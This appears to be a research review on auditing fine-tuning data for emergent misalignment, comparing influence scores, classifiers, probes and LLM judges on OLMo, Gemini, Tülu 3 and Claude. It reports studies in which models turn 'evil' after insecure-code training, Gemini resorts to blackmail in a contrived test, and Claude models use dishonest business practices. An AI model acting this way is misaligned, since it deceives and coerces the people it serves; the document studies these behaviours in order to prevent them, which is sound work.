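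Paulo and colleagues compared influence scores with WildGuard, a classifier that flags harmful requests and responses. WildGuard labelled all the bad advice harmful, so they ranked the examples by the probability it assigned to that label. Removing the 20% ranked most harmful had no significant effect on misalignment, and removing the 20% ranked least harmful raised the misalignment rate only to about 47%. WildGuard's ranking worked better for choosing small training sets. It produced a graded effect there, as influence scores did, but usually a smaller one. They caution that nobody calibrated WildGuard's probabilities for this purpose, so a better measure of harmfulness might close some of the gap.

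### Sorting bad from good

A reader does much better when the data mixes harmful and harmless examples. Rosser and Lee combined 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary chatbot conversations, removed half of the total with each method, and retrained. They collected 100 answers to each of eight standard questions. Their LLM judge was Gemini 3 Flash, with a rubric for the behaviour. The activation method and the probe both score examples by a direction in the model's activations. The last row of the table uses the true labels.

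| Method | Misaligned answers (%) | Finance examples removed | Finance examples left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 18.72 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Random | 13.94 | 3,019 | 2,981 |
| EK-FAC | 12.15 | 4,249 | 1,751 |
| Activations | 6.14 | 4,058 | 1,942 |
| Probe | 2.65 | 4,583 | 1,417 |
| LLM judge | 0.00 | 5,837 | 163 |
| True labels | 0.00 | 6,000 | 0 |

The judge found nearly all the finance examples, and removing the examples it selected eliminated the measured misalignment. EK-FAC did only 1.8 points better than random removal, which is about the gap that sampling noise alone would produce with 800 answers per model.

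The number of finance examples left in the data does not fully explain how the methods rank. The activation method left more of them than EK-FAC did, yet the resulting model was only half as misaligned. The activation method may have removed the finance examples that mattered most, something gradients did well in the experiments on wrong advice. But Rosser and Lee report only one rate per method, so another random seed might change the ranking.

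A method could also do well on this mixture just by recognising finance, because all the harmful examples are about money and the harmless ones are general conversation. Rosser and Lee told the judge to ignore the topic, but their design can't show whether any of the methods relied on it.

Paulo and colleagues tested their own mixture, half good advice and half bad. WildGuard told the halves apart almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet when each method removed the 20% of the mixture it ranked worst, the models trained on the remaining data were slightly less misaligned with EK-FAC than with WildGuard. WildGuard removed only bad advice, which left bad advice as 37.5% of the remaining data. About 96% of what EK-FAC removed was bad advice, which left 38.5%, but the examples it removed were more harmful. The two methods did equally well at choosing safe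 data, since models trained on only the 20% that either method ranked safest showed no misalignment.

Much of the disagreement between the studies comes from how much data is removed. In both mixtures, half the data is harmful. An auditor who removes half the data can remove every harmful example, so the best method is the one that recognises harm most accurately, and how the harmful examples rank against each other hardly matters. An auditor who removes a fifth has to leave most of the harmful examples in, so it helps to pick the worst ones. When all the data is harmful, a method can only help by picking the worst examples. Outside experiments, the auditor does not know what share of the data is harmful, and a reader's verdicts are a sensible place to start because they also give an estimate of that share.

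EK-FAC also worked less well for Rosser and Lee than for Paulo and colleagues. In Rosser and Lee's test, removing half the data removed 70.8% of the finance examples. If the scores of the harmful and harmless examples are both bell-shaped with the same spread, this implies an AUROC of about 0.78, well below Paulo and colleagues' 0.92. The choice of query may be one reason. Paulo and colleagues' judge-weighted query contrasts misaligned answers with aligned ones, and Rosser and Lee do not describe a similar contrast.

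Kowal and colleagues also used half-harmful datasets. They found that training on only the top-ranked 10 to 20% of examples could make a model more "evil" than training on the whole mixture. For insecure code, the whole mixture gave an "evil" score near 1 out of 100, and the selected subset gave about ten times that. Some of the increase may come from removing harmless examples, because a subset made up entirely of harmful examples has twice the mixture's proportion of them. Training on a random sample of the harmful half would show how much the ranking adds.

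Insecure code is a stricter test when the harmless examples are also code. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used the original 6,000 insecure examples and their 6,000 secure counterparts. They collected clearly misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming from models fine-tuned on the insecure code. They scored each training example by how closely its gradient matched the gradients of those answers. To save computation, they ignored curvature and used only gradients from the last four transformer blocks.

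The AUROC was 0.865 for a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters but only 0.604 for a Qwen coding model. The two sets of code match closely, so a difference in topic cannot explain the Mistral result, which is good evidence that gradients can connect a security hole to an apparently unrelated harmful answer. The Qwen result would be of little practical use. If the scores are again bell-shaped, removing the top-scoring half of the combined data would catch about 78% of the insecure examples with the Mistral scores and 57% with the Qwen scores, compared with 50% for random removal.

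### Do models agree on the worst examples?

Paulo and colleagues repeated their test on ten more models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. All of them became misaligned after training on the wrong advice. In every case, removing the most influential fifth of the examples left less misalignment than removing the least influential fifth, though the gap was often smaller than for OLMo.

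The models' rankings of which examples were worst matched only partly. The rank correlation between two models' scores was mostly between 0.3 and 0.6 on car advice, and was negative for some pairs of models on career and education advice. Two runs of the same model with different seeds had a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, far above the near-zero correlations that Lee and colleagues found between runs of small models trained from scratch. Two likely reasons are that every fine-tuning run starts from the same pretrained weights, and that Paulo and colleagues used gradient similarity, which misses some of the differences between runs that Lee and colleagues' method detects.

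Two sets of scores can agree and both be wrong, so Paulo and colleagues also retrained OLMo on data filtered with other models' scores. This generally changed misalignment in the intended direction, but by less than filtering with OLMo's own scores. The same was true when they filtered data for Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Borrowing scores from a model in the same family gave no clear advantage. A developer could therefore use another model's scores for a rough first pass, but would do better to compute them on the model in question.

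Some models may have no stable effect to trace. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but only two of the 12 open models they tried showed it consistently across seeds. The misalignment also appeared late in training, when the model had nearly finished learning the intended task, so they argue that developers can often avoid it by stopping earlier.

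In the experiments on wrong advice, by contrast, a random 5% of the data, or fewer than 20 training steps, was enough to misalign OLMo. This may be because the test questions are closer to the training data. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained on medical data, they found that misalignment was harder to separate from the intended task if the two were close in meaning. Many of the 44 test questions ask for advice, for example about a pan of burning oil or a child who may have swallowed a battery. Misaligned answers to these are close to what the model learned in training, and Paulo and colleagues found that questions about safety and harm generally drew the most misaligned answers.

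### Text that matches a harmful persona

Activation-based scores rest on the assumption that training on text that strongly activates a harmful persona will also instil that persona. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues tested this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They fine-tuned four open models on either harmful or good advice and used sparse autoencoders to find features that the harmful advice amplified. Several of these features could cause misalignment directly. One of them responds to "evil" jailbreak personas. When they added it to the activations of an aligned Gemma 3 27B, 62% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on harmful advice.

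They next ranked one million web pages by how strongly each page activated the harmful features on average. The top pages included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of abusive relationships and sarcastic political posts. For three features, they filtered the top pages for quality and harmful content, had a language model write a question that each page could answer, and removed menus, share buttons and other web clutter. They then fine-tuned models on up to 1,000 of these question-answer pairs. In a second version, GPT-4o-mini used each page only as inspiration for a new question and answer.

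The web pages did not reliably cause misalignment. The highest misalignment rate was 4.58%, for a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. The synthetic pairs raised the rate to 10.42% for Gemma 3, with 9.58% of answers incoherent. Pairs based on one Gemma model's feature also misaligned the other Gemma model. When Vetter and colleagues wrote synthetic pairs from random web pages instead, the rate for Gemma 3 was 3.96%. Both the subject matter and the way the pairs presented it therefore seem to have contributed.

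An activation score can therefore correctly predict a model's activations but not its behaviour. In a separate check with 23 features, Vetter and colleagues trained models on the unedited top pages for each feature, and 21 of the features became more active, as expected. But the models mostly began to write like web pages, without adopting the persona when they answered questions. For an auditor, a villain's monologue in a collection of stories may thus be a false alarm, while a short answer in an assistant's voice deserves more attention.

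The evidence that human-written text is harmless is weaker than these figures suggest. Most of the runs on web pages damaged the models' ability to answer questions coherently, and an incoherent answer cannot count as misaligned. The low learning rate kept Gemma 3 coherent when it trained on 500 web pages, and 0.83% of its answers were misaligned. But training on 1,000 synthetic pairs at the same rate gave only 2.08%. Each model gave 240 answers, so the two results differ by three misaligned answers, five against two. The web pages also differed from the synthetic pairs in format and authorship, and Vetter and colleagues leave open which of the two matters. Training on assistant-style answers written by people would help settle the question.

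### Choosing test prompts by task

Every result above depends on the test questions, so an auditor needs some basis for choosing them. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* separates a prompt's topic from its task, meaning what the user wants the model to do. The researchers combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarising) to make twelve sets of harmful examples. They fine-tuned a model on each set and tested each model on all twelve combinations.

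Misalignment spread more readily to other topics than to other tasks. A model trained on harmful medical tutoring, for instance, was more likely to mislead a finance student than to write a misleading medical summary. Training on either advice or tutoring strongly affected the other, possibly because both let the model tell the user what to do. Training on some tasks also spread misalignment more than training on others. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average rate over all twelve combinations was 69.4% after training on harmful tutoring, 59.6% after advice, 56.7% after critiques and 22.7% after summaries.

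The researchers tested the pattern on artificial data, where they could control how similar the domains and tasks were. They trained a small model from scratch on sequences of meaningless tokens. Each task had two valid rules for choosing an answer, such as picking the first item that appears once or the first that repeats, and the researchers labelled one rule "misaligned". After ten training steps on the misaligned rule for one task in one domain, the model used that rule 84 to 93 percentage points more often on the same task in all five domains, including one with almost nothing in common with the training domain. On the other five tasks, the increase ranged from about zero to 78 points and was largest where the selection rules were similar to those of the trained task. Because the artificial answers have no harmful content, the experiment is evidence about how training generalises but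 not about what makes a persona harmful.

An auditor with a medical tutoring dataset should therefore test both tutoring in other subjects and other kinds of medical request. A test set that varies only the topic could make misalignment look more general than it is, and one without the training task could miss most of it.

Prompts also differ in how much room they leave for a harmful answer. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, a language model rated 240 prompts for this before seeing any answers. It gave a high rating to a complaint about a husband and a low one to a request to check some old cooking rules. Fine-tuned models gave more misaligned answers to higher-rated prompts. Auditors could use such ratings to avoid filling a test set with questions on which almost any model would look safe.

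The task mattered much less when the researchers tried to repair a misaligned model. Further fine-tuning on good examples from most of the twelve combinations brought misalignment close to zero, whichever task had caused it. If this result is reliable, a developer could sometimes repair a model without finding the examples responsible. But the test used 240 ordinary prompts, and ordinary prompts can fail to reveal misalignment that other prompts bring out, as happened with Dubiński and colleagues' diluted insecure-code models.

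## Why does filtering often fail on ordinary post-training data?

Unlike researchers who plant harmful examples, developers of ordinary chatbots rarely know which parts of their post-training data, the data that turns a pretrained text predictor into an assistant, will cause trouble. They assemble this data from many collections, and the finished model picks up behaviours that nobody planted. To remove such behaviours from OLMo 3, Rosser and Lee scored every example for its contribution to a behaviour, deleted the highest-scoring ones and trained the model again. This worked reliably for only one of seven behaviours.

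### Seven behaviours in OLMo 3

Rosser and Lee started from OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. Ai2's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, with a lot of mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning. Rosser and Lee then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the supervised data for OLMo 3's reasoning version.

The seven behaviours chosen were all more common after fine-tuning. The tuned model more often used bold text and other formatting, presented both sides of a question, cited ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, and gave answers that were politically liberal or closer to the Chinese government's positions. It also more often told upset users that their feelings were valid, and refused harmful requests while steering the user elsewhere.

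Four methods scored every example for each behaviour: an LLM judge, a probe, a comparison of activations before and after fine-tuning, and EK-FAC. The model was then retrained without the top-scoring 10% or 25% of examples and tested on 100 questions. The control was a model retrained after removing the same number of random examples. At 10%, no method clearly beat random removal for any behaviour except refusal, and at 25% the results were little better. A simple programming error is unlikely to explain this, because the same methods had mostly worked on the mixture of risky financial advice and ordinary chat.

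The phrase "your feelings are valid" is the most puzzling case. Only about 0.2% of the documents, or roughly 50, pair "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern". Removing 2,500 documents did not reduce the model's use of the phrase, whichever method chose them, but Rosser and Lee do not say how many of the 50 were among those removed. They instructed their judge to ignore the topic and look for indirect influences such as deference and hedging, so it may have passed over some documents that contain the phrase. Deleting all 50 by keyword search would be a simple and more direct test.

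Bold text allowed a more direct test, because two asterisks mark it in the data. Rosser and Lee removed the asterisks and retrained, but the share of answers with bold text did not fall. An answer with one bold word counted the same as an answer with many, so the amount of bold text per answer could have fallen without changing this share.

Most of the behaviours, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides, still appeared when the mid-trained model was fine-tuned on coding problems alone or on reasoning and science problems alone. The tendencies to use bold text and validate feelings were weaker, and refusal did not increase.

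Refusal was also the behaviour that filtering could reduce, with the judge and the probe working best. To test whether adding documents could produce refusals, Rosser and Lee took the quarter that these methods had ranked highest for refusal and added them to the coding data. The model refused again, at a higher rate than the model trained without the top 10%. The relevant documents therefore seem necessary for much of the behaviour and sufficient to produce it.

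These experiments used a low-compute approximation of the real training. The tuned model gave a usable, in-role answer only 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the version Ai2 published. With 100 answers per model, the difference between two behaviour rates near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the tests could easily miss a modest effect. Filtering might also have a different effect under full fine-tuning on all the data. Still, if a few thousand documents were responsible for most of a behaviour, removing them should have produced a detectable drop.

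### Two ways to defeat a filter

Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach these behaviours through a weak signal spread across nearly all the data, so no small group of examples is responsible. Alternatively, the mid-trained model may already have an assistant persona, a set of habits that tend to occur together, and almost any assistant data may bring it out.

Both explanations imply that the effect levels off as training examples accumulate. As an illustration, suppose that every example contributes equally and that the behaviour rate after training on *n* examples is

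$$r(n) = r_{\max}\left(1 - e^{-n/k}\right)$$

With *k* = 5,000, training on 25,000 examples brings the rate to 99.3% of its maximum. Removing a quarter of them lowers it only to 97.6%, and training on just 5,000 brings it to 63%. This pattern would match Rosser and Lee's results, in which large removals did little and a narrow slice of the data produced much of the behaviour. No ranking could beat random removal here, because the examples are interchangeable.

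An accurate influence score would also be tiny here, because the slope of the curve at 25,000 examples is about a thirtieth of the average contribution per example. Each example would look almost irrelevant, although the examples together produce the whole effect.

Rosser and Lee lean towards the persona explanation for most of the behaviours. The mid-trained model often went off task, and only 14.5% of its responses were usable as assistant answers. When they started its reasoning with "Okay", or counted only usable answers, its behaviour moved closer to the tuned model's, and for some behaviours the gap closed. The gap did not close for bold text, refusal or validation of feelings, the behaviours that training on code brought out least.

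In another test, the mid-trained model and the published OLMo model each continued responses from the published model that had been cut off just before one of the behaviours appeared. The mid-trained model also showed most of the behaviours, which suggests that they were generic chatbot habits it already had. The exceptions were refusal and validation of feelings, which fine-tuning seems to have taught. Yet filtering reduced refusal but not validation, so a pre-existing persona cannot fully explain why filters fail.

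Mid-training seems to make behaviours harder to filter out, but the fine-tuning data can probably teach many of them too. Rosser and Lee also started from a version of OLMo from before mid-training. This model produced a usable answer only 0.6% of the time, and the "Okay" opening did not help. After four times as much fine-tuning as in the main experiment, it became a coherent assistant with mostly the same behaviours. When they repeated the filtering for two of these behaviours, it worked somewhat better than before, especially for validation of feelings at 10%. Training on a narrow slice of the data also fell further short of training on the full sample.

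### Changing the teacher in Gemini

Google DeepMind's interpretability team met the same problem in Gemini. In *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, the team fine-tuned pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini's supervised data alone. The production versions had gone through further stages such as reinforcement learning, but the two sets of models scored similarly on tests of misaligned choices, unsafe answers, excessive refusals and cheating on programming tasks. The supervised data is therefore a sensible place to look for the source of Gemini's behaviour, although the comparison does not separate its effect from that of pretraining. The team does not claim that the result holds for other model families.

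In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* followed up by examining three traits that Gemini 3 Flash shows after supervised fine-tuning and OLMo 3 does not. Gemini expresses negative emotion when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong. It doubts that the year is 2026 when summarising documents from that year. It resorts to blackmail in a contrived test that gives it a motive and an opportunity.

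The researchers fixed a set of 10,000 prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data and varied which models wrote the responses. One version kept the original responses from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. In the others, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1 answered the same prompts. The researchers then fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each version, which is teacher-student distillation with a different teacher each time.

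Date confusion and blackmail depended on the teacher, the model that wrote the training responses. Both persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the responses, but not with OLMo's original responses. With Kimi and GLM as teachers, the student's scores also moved toward the teacher's. Negative emotion fell with OLMo's prompts and hardly depended on the teacher, so it may come from Gemini's own prompts or from responses that only those prompts elicit.

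Next, Google DeepMind looked for smaller groups of prompts that were responsible for these behaviours. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, Gemini's response or the one from OLMo's data mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses for these prompts and OLMo's for the rest was enough to produce date confusion, and swapping the two sources removed it. But when the researchers dropped the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's responses to the others, date confusion hardly changed. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts where one of the responses involved role-play.

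Replacing responses probably works better than dropping them because it trains the student on an alternative. If the 734 prompts are dropped, the student has no direct examples of how to treat dates and may generalise from the thousands of Gemini responses that remain. Using OLMo's responses to those prompts instead gives it hundreds of examples of handling dates without Gemini's doubts. An auditor who tested only deletion would have concluded that these prompts had little to do with the trait.

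Google DeepMind set out seven possible reasons why filtering fails. The evidence bears on them unevenly:

| Proposed reason | How the trait would survive filtering | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mild examples | Faint versions of the trait escape the filter, and the model generalises from them | Open; it would explain why dropping prompts had little effect |
| Subliminal learning | A student with the same initial weights as its teacher absorbs the trait from unrelated data | Against: teacher and student had different initial weights |
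| Persona from pretraining | Some data identifies the model as Gemini, and it adopts traits it associated with Gemini during pretraining | Against a simple version: the three traits responded differently |
| Persona inferred from post-training | The remaining responses fit an assistant that also has the trait | Mild support: more Gemini responses generally meant more of the trait |
| Gaps in the prompts | No prompt covers the situation, so the model falls back on habits from pretraining | Possible for negative emotion; does not explain the teacher's effect on the other two traits |
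| Bad prompts | Some prompts cause odd generalisation even with good responses | The same as for gaps in the prompts |
| Fixed by pretraining | The trait appears whatever the fine-tuning data | Against for date confusion and blackmail, which depended on the responses |

The slight support for an inferred persona comes from random mixtures of the two sets of responses. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share written by Gemini, while blackmail needed a smaller share and gave noisier results. We would also expect a gradual rise if mild examples were responsible, so this result does little to distinguish between the two explanations.

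Training on many different groups of Gemini responses increased blackmail. One group had only 89 responses to requests from a safety collection, where either Gemini's response or the one in OLMo's data was a refusal. Google DeepMind suggests that Gemini blackmails because it tends to role-play, and that students learn this tendency. OLMo's own good score is probably due in part to lack of ability, since it almost never noticed the opportunity for blackmail. After training on OLMo's responses, Gemini 3 Flash still noticed the opportunity nearly as often as before but was less likely to act on it, so its change in behaviour seems real.

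### Separating a spread-out signal from a persona

Changing the teacher could also separate the two explanations for OLMo's liberal lean. If a teacher without the lean rewrites every response, the lean should persist if any assistant data brings out a persona the model already has, and weaken if the responses themselves transmit it. Training on coding problems alone could not separate the explanations, because the same two teachers wrote OLMo's coding responses and its other responses. A liberal lean after that training could come from the mid-trained model or from some general feature of the teachers' style.

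The experiment should also vary the starting model. Two versions of OLMo, from before and after mid-training, could each be trained on responses from two teachers, one with the trait and one without, giving four runs on the same prompts. If the trait comes from a persona already in the starting model, the results should differ greatly between starting models and only slightly between teachers. If it comes from a signal in the responses, the reverse should hold. Of the two published studies, Rosser and Lee varied the starting model and Google DeepMind varied the teacher, but they studied different behaviours and used different models.

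Date confusion and blackmail depend on which teacher is used, so a persona that any assistant data would bring out can't explain them. The student might learn these traits from faint traces in the data or infer them from the teacher's general character. One could test this for date confusion by training Gemini 3.1 Pro to stop doubting dates, changing as little else as possible, and then using it as the teacher again. If the student still doubted dates, it would probably be inferring the trait from Gemini's general character. Isolating one trait may be hard, since training against one habit can change others.

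### Habits with a traceable source

Filtering works much better when a habit depends on a specific pattern in one part of the data. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an assistant that Ai2 built from Meta's Llama 3.1 and released with its training data. They argue that developers assemble post-training data from separate "chunks", each meant to teach one thing, and that a model also learns accidental features of each chunk. For example, the word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding collection. When a user writes in elaborate language, the model sometimes responds with code the user didn't ask for.

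To find such faults, Murray and colleagues built SURF, a search program that needs only a model's answers and a written description of the kind of failure to look for. It combines up to five short descriptions of prompts, such as "the query is about cars", and has a language model write a prompt that fits them all. A judge scores the answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. SURF keeps the highest-scoring cases in a list and gives each description *a* the weight

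$$w(a) = \sum_j s_j\,\mathbf{1}[a \in A_j]$$

where *s_j* is the score of case *j* and *A_j* is the set of descriptions behind its prompt. The next round favours descriptions with high weights, so the search concentrates on the features that cause failures. Rosser and Lee used SURF to help choose their seven behaviours.

A second tool, TURF, traces a failure to the training data. A language model describes each training prompt and each response in ten short phrases, and TURF groups similar prompt descriptions. When a model gives a faulty answer, one judge describes the answer without knowing what the fault is, and another picks the descriptions most responsible for the fault. TURF then finds the 1,000 response descriptions in the training data that are closest to those, and counts which kinds of prompt they came with. For the unwanted code, 831 of the 1,000 came with formal, elaborate prompts.

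TURF's results are correlations, but Murray and colleagues confirmed two of them by retraining. Tülu 3 often ends an answer to a two-part maths problem with "I hope it is correct", and more than 100,000 of its roughly 940,000 training examples contain this phrase. When the researchers deleted the phrase from all of them, the retrained model never used it. When they left some examples unedited, how often the model used it depended on the ratio of edited to unedited examples. Even with a perfect ranking, a filter that removed only 10% of the dataset would have left thousands of examples with the phrase.

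Deleting this phrase worked, but deleting bold marks from OLMo's data did not. A likely reason is that the model had no other source for the phrase. By contrast, bold text is common in chatbot answers, and OLMo's mid-training data already contained material from assistants.

The other retraining test examined why a model denied true facts. About 250 examples in Tülu 3's data correct a false premise in a question, such as the premise that James Watt invented the airplane. The model learned to object to this form of question even when its premise was true, and denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing these examples reduced the false denials, and so did adding similar questions with true premises and straightforward answers. The retrained models still rejected false premises more than 90% of the time.

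The 250 examples belong to a collection of about 11,000 that trains the model to push back against users. Leaving out the whole collection lowered the rate of false denials further, so even this narrow fault had more than one source. Adding balanced examples is similar to replacing responses in the Gemini experiment, since both show the model what to do where it goes wrong.

TURF looks for training responses that resemble the faulty answer, so it would be a poor tool for tracing emergent misalignment to insecure code. The retraining tests also left out the later stages of Tülu 3's training. Murray and colleagues found that those stages strengthened some learned habits and weakened others, with no clear pattern, but generally did not remove them.

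### The business training in Claude Opus 4.7

Developers sometimes remove a whole part of the training instead of choosing examples. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that training the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. Anthropic left this training out for Opus 4.8. The new model did not show the same misbehaviour in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model runs a retail business, but it was easier to scam, negotiated worse and made less money.

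Anthropic says it monitors how different training environments affect alignment, but does not explain how it traced the dishonesty to this one. The word "environments" suggests that the model practised tasks for rewards, although Ye and colleagues describe the source as a dataset. If the model did practise for rewards, the case is weaker evidence about filtering supervised examples than it first appears.

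The comparison between the two models is not a clean retraining check either, because a new release usually changes many things at once. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview had also used deceptive business practices in the simulation, so the training specific to Opus 4.7 was probably not the only cause. It also suggests that Opus 4.8 lost money partly because long reasoning filled its memory. Opus 4.8 did much better at a lower reasoning setting, but still worse than Opus 4.7. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described the newer Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models' behaviour.

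### What a failed filter proves

A failed filter shows that deleting those examples, in that quantity, does not remove the behaviour from that model. This is a good reason not to rely on the deletion as a remedy, but much weaker evidence that the attribution scores were wrong. Google DeepMind points out that attribution methods are usually meant to predict the effect of removing a small amount of data, and that this effect can be close to zero when any large enough part of the dataset would produce the behaviour. A ranking hides this, because some examples come top even when all the scores are low and nearly equal.

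An auditor can test the scores themselves by training on small, equal-sized sets from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking. With wrong career advice, Paulo and colleagues found much larger differences this way than by deleting examples. If models trained on the top and bottom sets for OLMo's liberal lean leaned liberal at the same rate, either the scores would be uninformative or the examples would be interchangeable. Finding another ranking whose top and bottom sets produced different rates would show that the original scores were uninformative, but failing to find one would not prove that the examples were interchangeable.

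A filter can also appear to succeed because retraining failed to produce a working assistant. In the OLMo experiments, removing the examples that the probe ranked highest for ethical frameworks seemed to work. But the retrained model also behaved like the mid-trained one on all the other behaviours, so the run had apparently failed to produce a proper assistant. More generally, Rosser and Lee found that models with lower behaviour scores often gave fewer usable answers. A retraining check should therefore measure whether the model still works as an assistant, and compare the behaviour only among usable answers.

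## How well can people and language models forecast effects by reading the data?

Reading a dataset takes fewer resources than any other way of auditing it, and it requires no access to a model's weights. It is therefore the baseline for every other method, since influence scores or activations are hardly worth computing if they forecast no better than a careful reader. Two studies from autumn 2026 measured how well readers forecast a dataset's effects. In one, leading language models did little better than chance, and in the other they did much better than machine-learning researchers.

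### AlignmentForecastBench

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces AlignmentForecastBench, a set of more than 5,000 forecasting questions. Each question names a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a failure mode, such as sycophancy or sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). The forecaster gives the probability that training the model on the dataset will make the failure meaningfully more common. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes.

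Ten of the datasets each contain one fault in one field, such as flattery in business advice or half-hearted help with code. Language models wrote these examples, and a GPT-5 monitor checked that a safety reviewer would not flag them. Six more datasets contain correct answers to factual questions. The remaining 16 come from two public chat collections, Dolci and UltraChat, and faulty examples make up 0% to 50% of their rows.

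To measure a failure mode, Chen and colleagues use 200 multiple-choice questions, each with four possible replies, one of them misaligned. A model answers every question 20 times, and the share of misaligned choices is its behaviour rate. A failure counts as having emerged only if the rise after training is statistically significant across the 200 questions and also exceeds a threshold:

$$\tau = \mu + K\sigma$$

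Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the change in the same model after training on each of the six factual datasets, which should do no harm. *K* is set for each model so that, on average, at most 5% of results from held-out factual datasets exceed the threshold. The threshold matters because, with 200 questions, even a rise of half a percentage point can be statistically significant.

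The test set pairs the five most capable models with nine datasets that the trained forecasters had not seen. The failure emerged in 95 of its 426 cases (22%).

The 17 frontier language models tested did poorly when prompted directly, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65. The prompt included a definition of the failure, ten of the multiple-choice questions, 100 training examples, a description of the target model with its failure rate before training, and the rule for emergence. Balanced accuracy, which is accuracy when half the cases are positive, was 48.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51.0% for Claude Fable 5. Target models that forecast their own behaviour had an AUROC of 0.448, slightly worse than guessing. Showing the forecasters 200 or 350 training examples instead of 100 did not help.

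Forecasts improved when the prompt included results from weaker models already fine-tuned on the same dataset. For three frontier models, AUROC rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76. But getting those results takes several training runs on the dataset, so the forecasts no longer rely on reading the data alone.

### The decomposed forecaster

Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the task into parts. A GPT-5 agent samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 rows, can search the rest, and writes a report of at most 200 words on any harmful patterns and how common they are. For the flattering business advice, the report noted that nearly every response endorsed the user's premise. Gemini 2.5 Pro then reads the report and some of the rows, and scores how coherently the data pushes a model toward a given failure. A logistic regression combines this score with three other signals:

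| Signal | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| α, base rate | How often this failure emerged in earlier training runs on other datasets | +0.96 |
| γ, coherence | How consistently and deliberately the data pushes toward this failure | −0.50 |
| *B*, broad spillover | The dataset's highest coherence score for any of the failure modes | +2.40 |
| *b*, susceptibility | How often the target model chooses the misaligned reply before training | −0.19 |

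With each signal expressed in standard deviations from its average, the forecast is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(-1.97 + 0.96\alpha - 0.50\gamma + 2.40B - 0.19b)}}$$

If every signal is average, the forecast is 12%. If γ and *B* are both one standard deviation above average, it rises to 48%. With γ and *B* still at that level, the forecast is 71% for a failure mode that emerges unusually often (α = 1) and 26% for one that rarely emerges (α = −1).

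*B* is the highest of the γ scores, so the two are almost perfectly correlated, and the regression uses one to correct the other. The negative weight on γ therefore does not mean that pushing a model toward a failure makes the failure less likely. Refitting the forecaster without γ barely changed its accuracy.

The decomposed forecaster reached an AUROC of 0.801, a balanced accuracy of 69.7% and a Brier score of 0.134. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the failure emerged, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. Forecasting 22% for every case would score 0.173, and the forecaster's score is a little under a quarter lower than that.

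Some of this success comes from knowing which failures are common. The base rate α alone reached 0.713, better than any frontier model prompted directly. But α is the same for every dataset, so it cannot show which of two datasets is more likely to cause a given failure. On that comparison, the forecaster had an AUROC of 0.79, and a version that never read the data had 0.70. Reading the data did not help with comparing different models and failures for the same dataset. Chen and colleagues conclude that their forecaster mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is and can only weakly predict how a particular model will react to it.

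The coherence score alone, which uses no results from earlier runs, reached 0.717. Language models therefore seem better at describing what is wrong with a dataset than at turning that description into a probability. When given all four signals, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked cases nearly as well as the regression, with an AUROC of 0.785, but its Brier score of 0.206 was worse than that of forecasting 22% every time.

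The test covers a narrow range of data, since six of the nine test datasets are versions of UltraChat. When Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 200 random choices of test models and datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

### What a warning is worth

A balanced accuracy of 69.7% does not mean that a warning is right 69.7% of the time. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity (the share of real failures that trigger a warning) and specificity (the share of harmless cases that get an all-clear). Suppose that both equal 69.7%. With failures in 22% of cases, the chance that a warning is right is

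$$\frac{0.697 \times 0.22}{0.697 \times 0.22 + 0.303 \times 0.78} \approx 0.39$$

In 1,000 such cases, the forecaster would give about 390 warnings, of which 153 would be right, and about 610 all-clears, of which 544 would be right. A warning thus raises the probability of failure from 22% to 39%, and an all-clear lowers it to 11%.

A warning is wrong three times in five, so it is a better reason to do a trial run and measure the behaviour than to discard the dataset. If the trial would reliably detect the failure, it is worth doing whenever the expected cost of missing the failure exceeds the cost of the trial. After a warning, the failure would have to cost more than about 2.5 times as much as the trial, and after an all-clear, more than about 9 times as much. The forecast therefore changes the decision only when the failure would cost between about 2.5 and 9 times as much as the trial.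 A developer should test for a serious failure such as deception whatever the forecast, and forecasts are then mainly useful for deciding which datasets and behaviours to test first.

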